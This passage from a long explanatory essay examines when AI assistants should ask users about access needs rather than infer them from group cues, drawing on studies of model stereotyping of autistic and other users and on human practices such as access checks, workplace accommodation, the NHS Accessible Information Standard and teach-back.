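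Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because the recommendations took account of people's replies, and requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% to 11%. The experiment can't separate the effect of a more suitable answer from the effect of having been asked. But the broken requirements were the same in both groups, so a lock that suited someone's taste could still arrive a week late.

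The requirements in this experiment resemble needs, and the assistant's questions were about preferences. Suppose a wheelchair user asks for a restaurant without steps. The assistant asks whether they want somewhere quiet or lively, then recommends a quiet place with three steps at the door. The experiment suggests that the user is less likely to notice the steps than if the assistant had asked nothing. But a wheelchair user has probably learned to check for steps, whereas the participants were reading about imaginary situations, and a bad recommendation would not have affected them.

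Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should recheck its answer wherever it has asked a question, and tell the user which requirements it has checked. It could also ask the user to compare the answer with their requirements, though this would add another question. The researchers haven't tested these ideas. Pointing out a mistake might not always be enough, because participants kept the flawed part of the recommendation in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the problem.

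### What developers tell their models

Developers have long told models in published guidance to ask questions, without saying how often. The first version of OpenAI's rules, described in its *Introducing the Model Spec*, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". The early 2025 guideline listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* uses "when appropriate" instead. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI acknowledged that some of its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts".

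Guidelines with phrases like "when appropriate" leave the model to judge when to ask, and that judgment depends on its training. A model that asks in half of its sessions and one that never asks could both arguably be following such a guideline.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on context. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, which would include a need the user hasn't mentioned. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully," explains how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. OpenAI has also retired most of its detailed style guidance.

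Memories can't help with a new user, and outdated or irrelevant memories can mislead the assistant. Relying on a remembered need is safest when the assistant tells the user it is doing so, so that the user can correct any mistake.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions line by line and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. One of his criticisms is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Deciding whether to ask or assume is often difficult, especially when the need is rare and the harm would be serious.

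Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), sets out the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have and plays a central part in its training. It can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less often than GPT-5.2 in the office tasks, because Anthropic published it in January 2026, after releasing Sonnet 4.5.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also started to build questions into their products. Zheng and colleagues cite as examples the documentation for OpenAI's deep research tool, which writes long reports, and for Anthropic's kit for building agents. A wrong assumption can waste a lot of work in a long task, so a question is easier to justify. In a shorter task, someone who needs a list of phone plans instead of a table may still have to ask for it.

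## Why not infer needs from who the user seems to be?

Inference takes none of the user's time. A correct guess saves a slow typist from answering a question, and it helps people who don't realise they could have asked for something different. Many inferences are also so ordinary that asking would be absurd. If someone writes in Portuguese, the assistant should answer in Portuguese.

People can also welcome answers adapted to who they are. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, showed 11 autistic adults how an AI answered the same request with and without a statement that the user was autistic. Several liked the answers for autistic users because they were more specific and suggested concrete actions, and one described the ordinary answers as "word vomit".

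*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) reports similar changes in two newer models, a GPT-5 chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the instructions included a profile of a user with ADHD, autism or dyslexia, the models used more headings, put more detail into each step, and used words like "maybe" and "perhaps" over 75% less often. But these changes help only the people who want them, and a group label is often a poor guide to who wants them.

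### Most members of a group may not have the need

Suppose 5% of the people in some group have a particular need, compared with 1% of everyone else. Members are then five times as likely to have the need, but an assistant that assumes they all have it is wrong about 19 in 20 of them.

Suppose also that a tenth of users belong to the group. Of 1,000 users, 100 are members, and five of them have the need. Among the other 900 users, nine have it. An assistant that asks only members about the need therefore misses nine of the 14 people who have it, or 64%.

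Both problems arise because the need is rare. Only 14 in 1,000 users have it, so a cue makes the need more likely than not only if it is more than about 70 times as common among users with the need as among those without it. Membership of this group is only 3.7 times as common among users with the need.

The assistant may also be wrong about who belongs to the group. If only 60% of the users it identifies as members are members, the share of identified users who have the need falls from 5% to 3.4%.

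### Guessing who the user is

Language models can form such guesses without being instructed to. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used 14,000 artificial conversations to study what leads to them. In each one, a simulated user introduced themselves and then sent six messages about food, drinks, hobbies or their character. Some introductions stated the user's age, gender, race or socio-economic status. The later messages mentioned either neutral things, such as bread, or things that people associate with a particular group, such as miso soup or beer.

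The researchers trained linear probes for each of three small open models. These simple classifiers predict from a model's internal activity which group it associates with the user. When users hadn't stated a race, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 predicted that they were Asian 7.4% of the time after they discussed only neutral topics and 98.8% of the time after they discussed stereotypically Asian ones. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

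Users couldn't have discovered this by asking. When the simulated user asked questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when one user asked for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

When users stated a gender that clashed with their interests, the probe for Llama still predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

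Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the guesses by adjusting the models' internal activity, using the patterns the probes had learned. This worked well when the user had stated an identity and the researchers pushed the model towards it. When the user hadn't stated one, the researchers pushed the model towards "no information", but its answers generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

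These conversations contained far more stereotypes than most real ones. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used conversations written by real people and found much weaker effects. In that study, Kimi K2.6, a large recent model, guessed seven facts about each user. Its guesses were better than always naming the most common group for only two of the seven, gender and English proficiency.

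They also added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of the conversations, this time using three smaller models. On the yes/no questions, no two groups got different answers to more than 2.5 questions in 50. Answers differed between individual conversations on as many as 25 in 50, mostly because people had discussed different topics. For example, the models suggested lower salaries to people who had discussed job hunting, and advised people to see a doctor more often if they had discussed pets. An assistant can therefore treat people differently for no good reason, even without inferring who they are.

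An assistant's answers change more when users state their identity than when they only leave clues to it. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race. When the user's message stated it, answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons. They differed in nine when the cue was a real conversation history, and in one when it was only a name in the developer's instructions.

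### What happens when users say they are autistic

Wohn and colleagues studied disclosure using 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier research, including that they are introverted, unemotional, honest or dangerous. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options. In the dilemma about introversion, a tired employee asks whether to join colleagues for drinks. Six language models each wrote 20 variations of each dilemma, which gave 120 dilemmas per stereotype.

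The same six models then chose one option in every dilemma and gave a reason. They did this ten times under each of four conditions: the user claimed to have the stereotypical trait, claimed to have the opposite trait, said they were autistic, or disclosed nothing. This produced about 345,000 responses.

The first two conditions checked that the dilemmas were relevant to the stereotypes. Claiming the trait instead of its opposite changed the advice significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Disclosing autism changed it in 36. The most consistent changes involved four stereotypes:

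| Stereotype | More common advice after disclosure | Models affected | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Decline a social invitation | 6 of 6 | 0.79 |
| Obsessive | Choose something familiar over something new | 6 of 6 | 0.73 |
| Uninterested in romance | Stay at home instead of going on a date | 5 of 6 | 0.40 |
| Dangerous | Avoid confronting someone | 5 of 6 | 0.20 |

The gap is the difference between the rates at which a model recommended an option with and without disclosure, divided by the larger rate. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the gap of 0.79, advising users to decline the invitation 74.4% of the time if they disclosed autism and 15.5% of the time if they didn't. On average, disclosure made the six models about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining. Disclosure had little effect in the dilemmas about low intelligence, meanness and honesty.

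Some of the 36 changes were small. With 1,200 answers in each condition, a difference of about four percentage points can be statistically significant.

Despite these results, the models don't seem to simply treat autistic users as introverted, obsessive and so on. If they did, disclosing autism should have the most effect in the same dilemmas in which claiming the trait does. This was partly true for introversion, where the correlation between the two effects was 0.55 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37 for GPT-4o-mini. But averaged over all the stereotypes, the correlation ranged from 0.01 for Qwen 3 to 0.33 for DeepSeek-V3.

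This explanation fits the dilemmas about confrontation especially badly. Three of the models recommended confronting someone more often when the user claimed to be dangerous, whereas disclosing autism generally made that advice less common. A general tendency to steer autistic users towards the safer option would explain the results better.

The interviewees disagreed about whether this caution was good for them. One woman "really appreciated" it because she didn't want an assistant to push her into something that would lead to burnout. Another was furious about advice not to ask someone out, and said such answers smear a statistic "across everybody". A man said the cautious advice was "keeping you safe" but "not helping you be you". Some people found the caution helpful in one situation and patronising in another.

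Their opinions also depended on how much of the reasoning they saw. When they saw only charts of how often the models recommended each option, many interviewees assumed the models were biased or condescending. Some changed their minds after reading a model's explanation, which often mentioned the user's comfort. But a considerate explanation doesn't show that the advice suits the person who gets it.

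Most of the 11 participants said they would disclose autism when asking for personal advice, including some who had harshly criticised the answers. All 11 were adults in the United States, and they saw only a few examples, which the researchers had picked. The dilemmas were also artificial, since a real assistant could suggest a compromise, such as going to the party for an hour.

### Newer models

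The six models came out in 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Newer studies have found related problems, but none of those described below repeats the test with social dilemmas, so they can't show whether the leading models at the end of 2026 would still steer autistic users away from parties.

Gupta and Buryi tested whether models encourage masking, which means hiding autistic or similar traits to seem "normal". Two AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 4, with higher scores for more encouragement. Adding a profile of the user changed the layout and tone of the answers but barely changed the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.56 without a profile and 0.58 with one, and the GPT-5 model averaged 0.78 and 0.76. The scores fell clearly only when the researchers also told the models how to adapt, for example by not advising users to imitate other people's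 behaviour. Claude then averaged 0.31 and the GPT-5 model 0.50.

Disclosure may also affect how well an assistant completes a task. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) measured how well AI agents completed harmless versions of tasks from a safety test. GPT-5.2 scored 62.3% on average with no information about the user. Its score was 55.7% with a short description of the user's job and hobbies, and 51.9% when the sentence "I have a mental health condition" was added. For Claude Opus 4.5, the scores were 59.5%, 50.7% and 44.6%. More than half of each drop came from the description of the job and hobbies, and the additional effect of disclosure was modest and not consistently significant.

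A profile can also reduce the number of options a user sees. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined 100 requests for advice with 50 imaginary users and identified which suggestions would be useful to each user. GPT-5.4 offered 87.4% of the useful suggestions without a profile and 34.2% with one. The omissions varied with users' gender, age and physical health. A shorter list can be easier to use, but users can't choose the useful suggestions it leaves out.

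*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) examined 450 model responses to questions about mental health. Disclosing an LGBTQIA+ identity sometimes led the model to generalise about gay men, or to treat sexuality as the real issue when the person had asked about something else.

### Telling adaptation from stereotyping

An assistant shouldn't ignore what users disclose. Wohn and colleagues argue that a difference in advice isn't enough to show bias, because most people who disclose autism expect the disclosure to make some difference.

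Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, offer a useful way to separate adaptation from stereotyping. They accept a claim about a user if it restates what the user said or goes one common-sense step further. They reject it if it relies on a belief about the user's group or has no basis at all. The same distinction works for needs:

| What the user says | A common-sense step | A guess about the group |
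|---|---|---|
| "I use a screen reader. How do I change this setting?" | Give keyboard commands instead of "click the green button" | Avoid tables in every later answer |
| "I'm autistic. Should I go to my colleague's party?" | Assume that they think autism may be relevant to the decision | Advise them to stay at home |
| "I love designing clothes. What should I read?" | Suggest books about fashion design | Assume that the user is a woman |

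Current models often go further than one step. Sun and colleagues gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, then asked them to do personal tasks such as choosing a gift or describing the person's home. All the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unacceptable claims 35–49% of the time. On average, about a tenth of all claims were stereotypes and almost a third were made up. The rates may be lower in ordinary use, because some of the tasks practically required invention, such as describing a stranger's home from their job and two hobbies.

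An assistant should also drop an adaptation when it conflicts with what the user says about themselves. If a user writes "I'm autistic and I love parties" and the assistant still advises them to stay at home because of their autism, it is relying on a stereotype. In the dilemmas about invitations, users differed only in whether they disclosed autism. They were all tired, so tiredness can't explain why the advice changed.

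Even if the models were reflecting a real difference between groups, that difference would justify different advice only if it were large enough to change which option is better. Suppose that in this situation, 30% of autistic people and 15% of others would be better off at home. If wrongly advising someone to go to the party is as bad as wrongly advising them to stay home, the best guess for both groups is still to go.

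Changing the form of an answer is usually safer than changing its substance. A user who gets a list can ask for a table instead, but a user who is advised to stay at home can't tell that someone else would have got the opposite advice. Changes of form can still be insulting. Some interviewees thought it condescending to assume that autistic users need extra help, and one compared a cold reply to an advice column for Spock, the unemotional alien in *Star Trek*.

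### Asking or offering instead of changing silently

An assistant could avoid many of these mistakes if it treated a cue or label as grounds for a question or an offer, but never for a silent change. To test this rule, we can return to the 1,000 users, 14 of whom have the need. Suppose that someone whose need goes unmet loses 20 points, and that the adaptation makes an answer 2 points worse for anyone who doesn't need it. As in the walk example, a question is a burden of 0.25 points, reading an offer is a burden of 0.05, and accepting the offer is a burden of 1. Compared with giving everyone the default, the total gains are:

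| What the assistant does | Everyone with the need accepts offers | Half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| Silently adapts for the group | −90 | −90 |
| Asks the group only | 75 | 75 |
| Asks everyone | 30 | 30 |
| Makes everyone an offer | 216 | 83 |
| Asks the group and makes everyone else an offer | 201 | 116 |

Silently changing the answer is worse than doing nothing, because it helps five people and gives 95 a worse answer. If everyone with the need accepts the offer, it is best to make the same offer to all users and ignore the cue. If only half accept, the cue helps decide whom to ask directly, as long as everyone else still gets the offer.

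The result would be different for an almost harmless adaptation, such as coded table headers. If an adaptation made the answer only 0.1 points worse for people who don't need it, silently adapting for the group would gain about 91 points, but silently adapting for everyone would gain 181.

The rule shouldn't require people to confirm a need they have already stated. The blind users who were told to "click the green button" didn't need another question. In dangerous cases, the assistant should also act before asking. If someone says she is pregnant and asks for a sushi recipe, the assistant can give her one with cooked fish and explain why.

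The same approach can help people who find it hard to reply. The assistant can make a change that is likely to help, tell the user, and provide a button to undo it. It does not always need to ask first, as long as the user can see the change and easily reverse it.

Users may also work out what an assistant has assumed about them from its questions, for example if it asks only those it thinks are autistic whether parties distress them. It could instead ask about the situation, such as whether the user would like ways to keep the evening short. This would be a reasonable question to ask any tired person, and the answer would be more useful than a label. Wohn and colleagues recommend that personalisation be voluntary, informed, reversible, specific and unburdensome, but acknowledge that making it more specific usually takes more effort from the user.

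Developers can't enforce the rule just by telling a model to follow it. In their 2026 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues told models not to base advice on any characteristics of the user, but this helped only with the political questions. Wang, Wu and colleagues had models consider, before answering, whether they needed the personal information. This made irrelevant references to it much less common in some models, but the share of useful suggestions that GPT-5.4-mini offered rose only from 39.1% to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% when it had no personal information.

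A more reliable method might be to have the model write the main answer without seeing the label, then use the label only to write an offer. The label couldn't then affect the main answer, but the assistant would have to do more work for each request and include any needs the user had stated when prompting the model for the main answer. None of these researchers tested this method.

Memory can make silent changes even harder to notice. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) gave ChatGPT accounts opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, then asked about other subjects in new conversations. The answers reflected the politics those opinions implied. For instance, accounts with typically Republican views got more mentions of "economy" and "local", while those with typically Democratic views got more of "democracy" and "global". The study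 used only eight questions and an older model, GPT-4o.

Users may not have chosen what the assistant remembers, either. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that what ChatGPT remembers depends more on the system than on users' requests. If an assistant saves anything after asking about the party, it should save the user's reply, such as "likes to leave early", not the guess that led to the question.

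## How do practitioners ask about access needs?

People who run classes, events, workplaces and clinics have long had to ask strangers what they need. They usually invite a reply and then act on it. An assistant could similarly offer to change its answer instead of changing it silently. Most of these methods come from experience, but researchers have tested one in trials, and surveys show how another works across a national health service.

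### Access checks and event forms

An access check is a short invitation, usually at the start of a class or meeting, to point out anything that would make it hard to take part. The University of Toronto's *Access Checks* suggests that the teacher first say that access is a shared responsibility and that the aim is to reduce the need to disclose a disability. The teacher then asks "Is there anything about the space … that we should address now?" and names any problems already noticed, such as "There is an echo in this room which may distort my voice."

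Mentioning the echo makes it easier for a student who can't hear to reply. The student knows that the room is part of the problem and that the teacher expects complaints, so they only have to say that they are having trouble.

A presenter can also say what is already in place. In an example from the University of Alberta's *Access Checks*, the presenter tells an online group "I have provided copies of the slides as a PDF with alt text" (written descriptions of images) and adds that captions are on. Someone who needs captions then doesn't have to ask for them. The presenter also invites people to report any other barrier through whatever channel they prefer. The university advises teachers to return to the check during the course.

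Event organisers have to ask in advance, because they can't book a sign language interpreter on the morning of the event. *Meet people's accessibility needs*, from the Australian government's Disability Gateway, advises them to explain the activity first, then list the available accommodations, and then ask whether the person needs anything else. Organisers shouldn't ask for medical information. Explaining the activity matters because needs depend on it. Someone with a bad back may need no accommodations at a seated talk but need a chair at a two-hour standing reception.

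The City of Portland's *Responding to an Accommodation Request* treats a request as the start of a conversation. If a speaker needs a late-afternoon slot, staff should agree and ask "How late are you thinking?" They shouldn't ask what medication the speaker takes, or say "But you don't look disabled!" If someone asks for large print half an hour before a meeting, staff might not have time to print it, but they could send the person a file to open on a laptop.

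None of these four guides reports a test of its advice, so we can't tell from them whether an access check leads more people to speak up. Some evidence suggests that experienced practitioners work in similar ways. For *Anticipate and Adjust* (2022), Mack, McDonnell and colleagues interviewed 17 accessibility experts in the United States and Canada about studies and events they had run. Thirteen were researchers and four were community organisers, and 14 of the 17 were disabled, deaf, neurodivergent or chronically ill.

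These experts almost always discussed access needs with participants before a study began. They also tried to discuss more than the disability they were studying. Christina, a blind researcher, had prepared tasks for blind participants when she learned that one of them also had a cognitive disability. She changed the tasks during the session as she found out what the person could do.

Mack and colleagues call the general approach anticipating and adjusting. The experts prepared for likely needs, but people often discovered new ones during an activity. John, who relies on captions, arranged the seats for himself, a deaf participant, a captioner and the interpreters, but then the sun came out and made his caption screen unreadable. Yuzu, who ran workshops, offered to rewind a video for anyone who wanted to see part again, so nobody had to explain why they had missed something.

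The interviewees described their own past work, so the study shows what experienced people do but not which of their practices make a difference. Mack and colleagues say that future studies should test specific techniques.

### Accommodation at work

The Americans with Disabilities Act generally requires US employers to provide "reasonable accommodation" for disabled workers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces this requirement. The EEOC's *What must an employer do after receiving a request for reasonable accommodation* describes an informal "interactive process", in which the employer and the worker clarify what the worker needs and choose an accommodation together. If the need is obvious, they may have little to discuss.

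Rennert (2023), an EEOC attorney, writes in *The Americans with Disabilities Act* that the process is meant to help employers decide based on facts instead of assumptions. She notes that the law doesn't strictly require the process, and warns that standardised questions make employers less likely to get helpful information.

The process normally begins with a request, which the employer has to recognise as one. In the EEOC's *Requesting Reasonable Accommodation*, a new employee who says that her wheelchair won't fit under her desk has made a request. An employee who asks for a new chair because his is uncomfortable has not, since he hasn't linked it to a medical condition. According to training slides from the State of Georgia, an employer may ask for medical information if the disability or the need for accommodation isn't obvious or known.

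These conditions limit what employers have to pay for, but they also penalise people who don't know what to say. If the man with the uncomfortable chair has arthritis and doesn't mention it, he may get nothing.

Employers can ask about access needs during hiring, before applicants raise them. The EEOC's *Reasonable Accommodation and Job Applicants* allows employers to tell applicants that the process includes, for example, a timed written test, and to ask whether they will need an accommodation for it. Before making a job offer, employers generally can't ask whether an applicant would need one for the job itself. The question about the test is less intrusive and probably easier to answer, since people can judge what they need for a timed test better than for a job they have never done.

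### The NHS standard

Since 2016, the NHS and publicly funded adult social care services in England have had to follow the Accessible Information Standard, which covers people who need accessible information or communication support because of a disability, impairment or sensory loss. NHS England's current guidance, *Accessible Information Standard*, has six steps. Staff identify a person's needs, record them, flag them so that colleagues notice, share them with other services, meet them, and review them.

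Staff should ask everyone about their access needs at first contact, including people who don't think of themselves as disabled. In a sample letter, NHS England asks patients to tell the surgery "if you find it hard to read our letters", if they lipread, or if they need longer appointments. The letter ends by inviting them to get in touch if something else would help. If a patient's records already contain a relevant diagnosis, the computer system should prompt staff to ask about it, so that they don't assume what the patient needs from the diagnosis alone.

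Practitioners should then record what the person needs. NHS England gives "Mr Smith is deaf" as an example of bad practice, because a receptionist who reads it can't tell whether to book an interpreter or face Mr Smith when speaking. A receptionist who reads "Mr Smith needs a British Sign Language interpreter" knows to book one. *They still phone even though they know I'm deaf* (Terry, Meara and England, 2024) reports on focus groups with 66 deaf and hard-of-hearing people in Wales. Its title gives an example of staff who know that someone is deaf but don't act on what that person needs.

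NHS England's *Accessible Information Standard requirements DAPB1605* is meant to make the remaining steps less dependent on memory. Computer systems must not produce a standard printed letter for someone who can't read one, and should preferably generate the right format automatically. Patients should know what their record says about their needs so they can correct it. At a later visit, a receptionist might mention that the record specifies large print and ask, "Is that still the case? Is there anything else that would help you?" The patient may have started using a screen reader since the last visit.

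Health staff often don't ask about access needs. For RNID's *Still ignored* (2025), two charities surveyed 1,114 people in England who are deaf or have hearing loss. Seventy percent said that nobody in the health service had ever asked about their information or communication needs. Only 13% agreed that staff asked more often than ten years earlier, and 55% disagreed.

Staff and patients gave very different accounts. Among staff, 85% said they knew how to find out whether a patient had communication needs, and 27% said they always learned of deaf patients' needs before meeting them. Only 2% of patients said staff always knew beforehand, and 77% said staff rarely or never did. The charities recruited patients partly through their own campaign networks, so people with bad experiences may be overrepresented. Staff can also overestimate how much they know, because they don't notice needs that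 nobody has recorded. Only 24% of staff said they could always meet deaf patients' needs, according to Healthwatch RBKC's *How accessible is your healthcare?* (2025).

Some patients state their needs clearly and still don't get what they asked for. In RNID's report, the comedian Samantha Baines describes asking for a lipspeaker (a person trained to be easy to lip-read) for a caesarean. The staff didn't know what one was, so she had to explain repeatedly and send them to a website. They eventually booked one, but her waters broke early and none was available. She says several health professionals have recorded her needs over the years, but she has had only one appointment where someone checked the record beforehand.

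Patients who have to keep explaining their needs also run out of energy. Parmar, Henshaw and colleagues surveyed 506 deaf or hard-of-hearing NHS patients in 2022 for *I always feel like I'm the first deaf person they have ever met* (2025), and 64.4% reported missing at least half of the important information in their appointments. One woman said she was extremely assertive about her needs, but that this was "exhausting, and I can't do it when I'm not mostly-well".

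Something can go wrong at many steps of the standard. If each of the first five worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of patients would get what they needed.

The surveys are evidence that the standard is poorly implemented, but they don't compare hospitals that follow it with ones that don't, so they can't show how well it works when staff follow it. Many staff may not know how to follow it, since 32% of those polled had never heard of it. RNID's press release *Major NHS training gap is putting millions of deaf people at risk* (2026) reports that the charity asked 212 hospital trusts about training, and only 11 of those that replied had trained at least half of their staff.

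The patient surveys also predate the current version of the standard. Visionary's *Review of the NHS Accessible Information Standard 2022* (2022) reported that 81% of patients surveyed had been to an appointment where staff didn't meet their communication needs. Healthwatch England's *The updated Accessible Information Standard is now available* (2025) explains that the June 2025 revision added the sixth step, reviewing needs. That may help patients whose records are out of date, but it won't help patients who were never asked about their needs.

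### Universal precautions and teach-back

Health educators assume that any patient might misunderstand, so they use plain language and check understanding with everyone. They call this universal precautions, after the hospital practice of wearing gloves with every patient because staff can't tell by looking who has an infection. Treating everyone this way protects people who hide that they read poorly, and staff don't have to guess who they are.

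Teach-back is the usual way to check a patient's understanding. A nurse explains something, asks the patient to say it back in their own words, explains again if anything is missing, and then asks again. Healthy North Coast's *Teach back Checklist* (2020) includes telling patients that the health worker is responsible for explaining clearly. For example, a flyer from the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona suggests saying "I want to be sure I explained how to take this medicine clearly" and then asking the patient to explain it back. The *Primary Care Health Literacy Assessment* from AHRQ, a US government health agency, likewise describes the purpose as finding out whether staff "have been clear enough".

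Asking "Do you understand?" is a poor substitute for teach-back, since people can say yes out of politeness or embarrassment, or because they wrongly think they do. The *Teach Back Guide* (2025) cites a 2008 study by Kemp, Floyd and colleagues in which patients preferred the teach-back request to be worded collaboratively.

Teach-back has much better evidence than access checks do, but the results are mixed. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. The clearest benefit, supported by moderate-certainty evidence, was that parents gave children's medicines more accurately and safely. Evidence for outcomes such as asthma control and parents' confidence was of low or very low certainty. The reviewers rated none of the main results as at low risk of bias.

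Most of the programmes combined teach-back with other help. In one emergency department trial, parents also got plain language, simpler leaflets and a standard dosing syringe. They became better at working out safe doses, but some of the improvement may have come from the syringe.

Studies of adults have the same problem. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* describes a heart-failure programme in which the share of patients readmitted within 30 days fell from 27.0% to 10.2%, but teach-back was only one part of the programme. In another study in the same review, patients who answered teach-back questions correctly were not significantly less likely to be readmitted within 30 days.

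People can also feel that they understand without knowing any more. *The Use of Teach Back at Hospital Discharge to Support Self-Management*, a small study of stroke patients, found that those who had teach-back felt better informed about their medicines a week later, but there was no significant difference in what they knew about new medicines or in how reliably they took them. Similarly, in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with AI recommendations, people who had answered questions felt better understood but accepted more flawed suggestions.

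### The steps they share

The methods overlap enough to combine into one procedure:

| Step | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Say what is already provided | People stay away because they assume that nobody has thought of them |
| Invite everyone | Staff ask only people who look disabled |
| Ask about the need, not the diagnosis | Staff know a label and still have to guess what to do |
| Give examples | People don't realise that their need counts, or that help exists |
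| Confirm | One side misunderstands the other and neither notices |
| Act | People explain their needs and nothing changes |
| Check again later | Staff rely on a record that is out of date |

No method weights all seven equally. For example, the workplace process usually starts only after a request, and teach-back focuses almost entirely on confirming.

The trials of teach-back support only the confirming step, and only indirectly, because they tested whether patients had understood staff. An access conversation also depends on whether staff have understood the patient. The other steps are plausible and customary among people with a lot of experience of disability, but we don't know how much each one adds.

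Acting on the answers may matter most, because it affects whether people answer next time. Asking and then doing nothing could be worse than not asking. The Inclusive Design Research Centre describes "consultation fatigue" among disabled people who keep giving feedback and rarely see any change. They trust the organisation less and become less willing to take part.

### A vague question or a specific one

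Many event forms end with a question like "Anything else you would like to tell us?" The newsletter article *"Anything else you want to tell us?" is not a valid substitute* argues that this is a bad way to ask about access needs. Disabled people look for a place to state their needs before they pay for a ticket, and a catch-all question suggests that the organiser hasn't thought about them. The replies also mix requests for captions with remarks about favourite colours, so somebody has to read them all to find the ones that need action.

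The article proposes three separate questions instead. The first is whether the person has a disability, the second is "Do you need an accommodation for your disability?", and the third is which accommodation they want. The first question would let organisers count their disabled participants, which can help them apply for funding. But someone losing their hearing with age may not think of themselves as disabled, so they may answer no and skip the rest. NHS England avoids this by keeping the question about needs separate from diversity monitoring. Organisers who want numbers for a grant could count requests for captions.

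Rennert's warning about standardised questions applies to the stage after a request, when the employer needs to learn about one person's situation. A standard opening question can still work if the follow-up questions are tailored to that person.

The best compromise is probably the NHS letter's approach of giving concrete examples and then leaving room for anything else. The open invitation suggested earlier for recipes, which asks whether anything would make one "hard or unsafe" to use, is already more specific than the catch-all question on an event form. An assistant can also pick out the relevant part of a rambling reply, which removes one of the article's objections, but it still has to show users that replying is worthwhile.

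### Forced intimacy

Even a well-worded question asks people to reveal something. Mia Mingus, whom the University of Washington School of Nursing's *Forced Intimacy* introduces as a writer and organiser for disability justice, uses "forced intimacy" for what disabled people have to share with strangers to get access, which can be personal information or physical closeness. In a passage quoted in Stimpunks' *Forced Intimacy*, she describes men who made offensive comments while pushing her wheelchair through airports, when she depended on them to reach her flight.

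Others have applied the term to their own lives. In *Forced Intimacy*, Dow (2024) writes about needing strangers' help to dress and shower. Linton (2025), a performer, had to describe a bowel routine to strangers to get suitable housing.

People may not feel free to decline even an invitation to share their access needs. Mingus told the Bay Area Reporter that non-disabled people can feel entitled to disabled people's time and attention, and that saying no can have serious consequences. Answering an access check aloud in a classroom also means disclosing something to everyone present. Shoshana, an expert whom Mack and colleagues interviewed, described her access needs as "preferences" to avoid revealing a disability to one of her research teams, which she didn't trust.

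NHS England requires services to meet needs but not always to use a patient's preferred format, although it says staff should take preferences into account. Under such a rule, someone who plays down a need may not have it met. When an adjustment is easy to make, it is safer to make it without asking whether it is a need or a preference.

Practitioners can often avoid asking about needs. Yuzu's offer to rewind the video helped people with poor concentration without identifying them. Some facilitators disclose a need of their own first. Heather, another expert, would tell participants "I've got a bladder the size of a walnut" and say that she would need a break every 20 minutes. She found that other people often wanted the breaks too. An assistant has no such need to disclose and shouldn't invent one, but it can offer a change without asking for a reason.

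### When two people's needs conflict

Accommodating one person's need can create a barrier for another. A participant who used a power wheelchair suggested meeting Heather on an outdoor patio in July, but Heather can't tolerate heat. Because each could say what they needed from a location, they were able to find one nearby with both wheelchair access and air conditioning.

Sometimes only one side has a need. Hazel, another researcher, gave up her preferred analysis software because her blind colleague couldn't use it and she had no strong reason for wanting it. When both sides have needs, Mack and colleagues suggest that the people in charge give up their own lower-priority needs before asking a participant to compromise, but they don't claim that this settles every case. John once worked with a participant whose preferred seating arrangement was inaccessible to him. They found a solution,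 but he still wonders whose needs should come first when there isn't one.

When people in a group have conflicting access needs, the Inclusive Design Research Centre recommends being open about the conflict, giving people more than one way to take part, and sometimes forming smaller groups with similar needs. But sometimes everyone has to read the same text. Zack, an autistic organiser, writes flyers in plain language, which some readers need and others find patronising. He hasn't found a solution, but he keeps the language plain and checks whether the tone would annoy him.

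An assistant could often write two versions of a text. A teacher could get one class handout in plain language and another with more detail, and let students choose without explaining why. An assistant has no access needs of its own to weigh against a user's, so it should change its default style whenever a user needs something else. The hard cases are those where people must share one version, such as live notes that a whole meeting reads on one screen.

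### Two minutes with a stranger

Practitioners ask early mainly because help takes time to arrange. An assistant can turn a table into a list in seconds, so it can answer first and adjust afterwards unless a mistake would be harmful or hard to undo. Disability Gateway advises organisers who can't ask participants in advance to make materials accessible by default and provide information in several formats. This advice also suits an assistant that answers before asking about needs.

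The practice that assistants can adopt most easily is saying what is already provided. The statement has to be short and true. For example, an assistant could begin with "These steps use only the keyboard. I can also give them for a mouse or touchscreen." A blind user learns that this is the right version, and everyone else learns what they can ask for.

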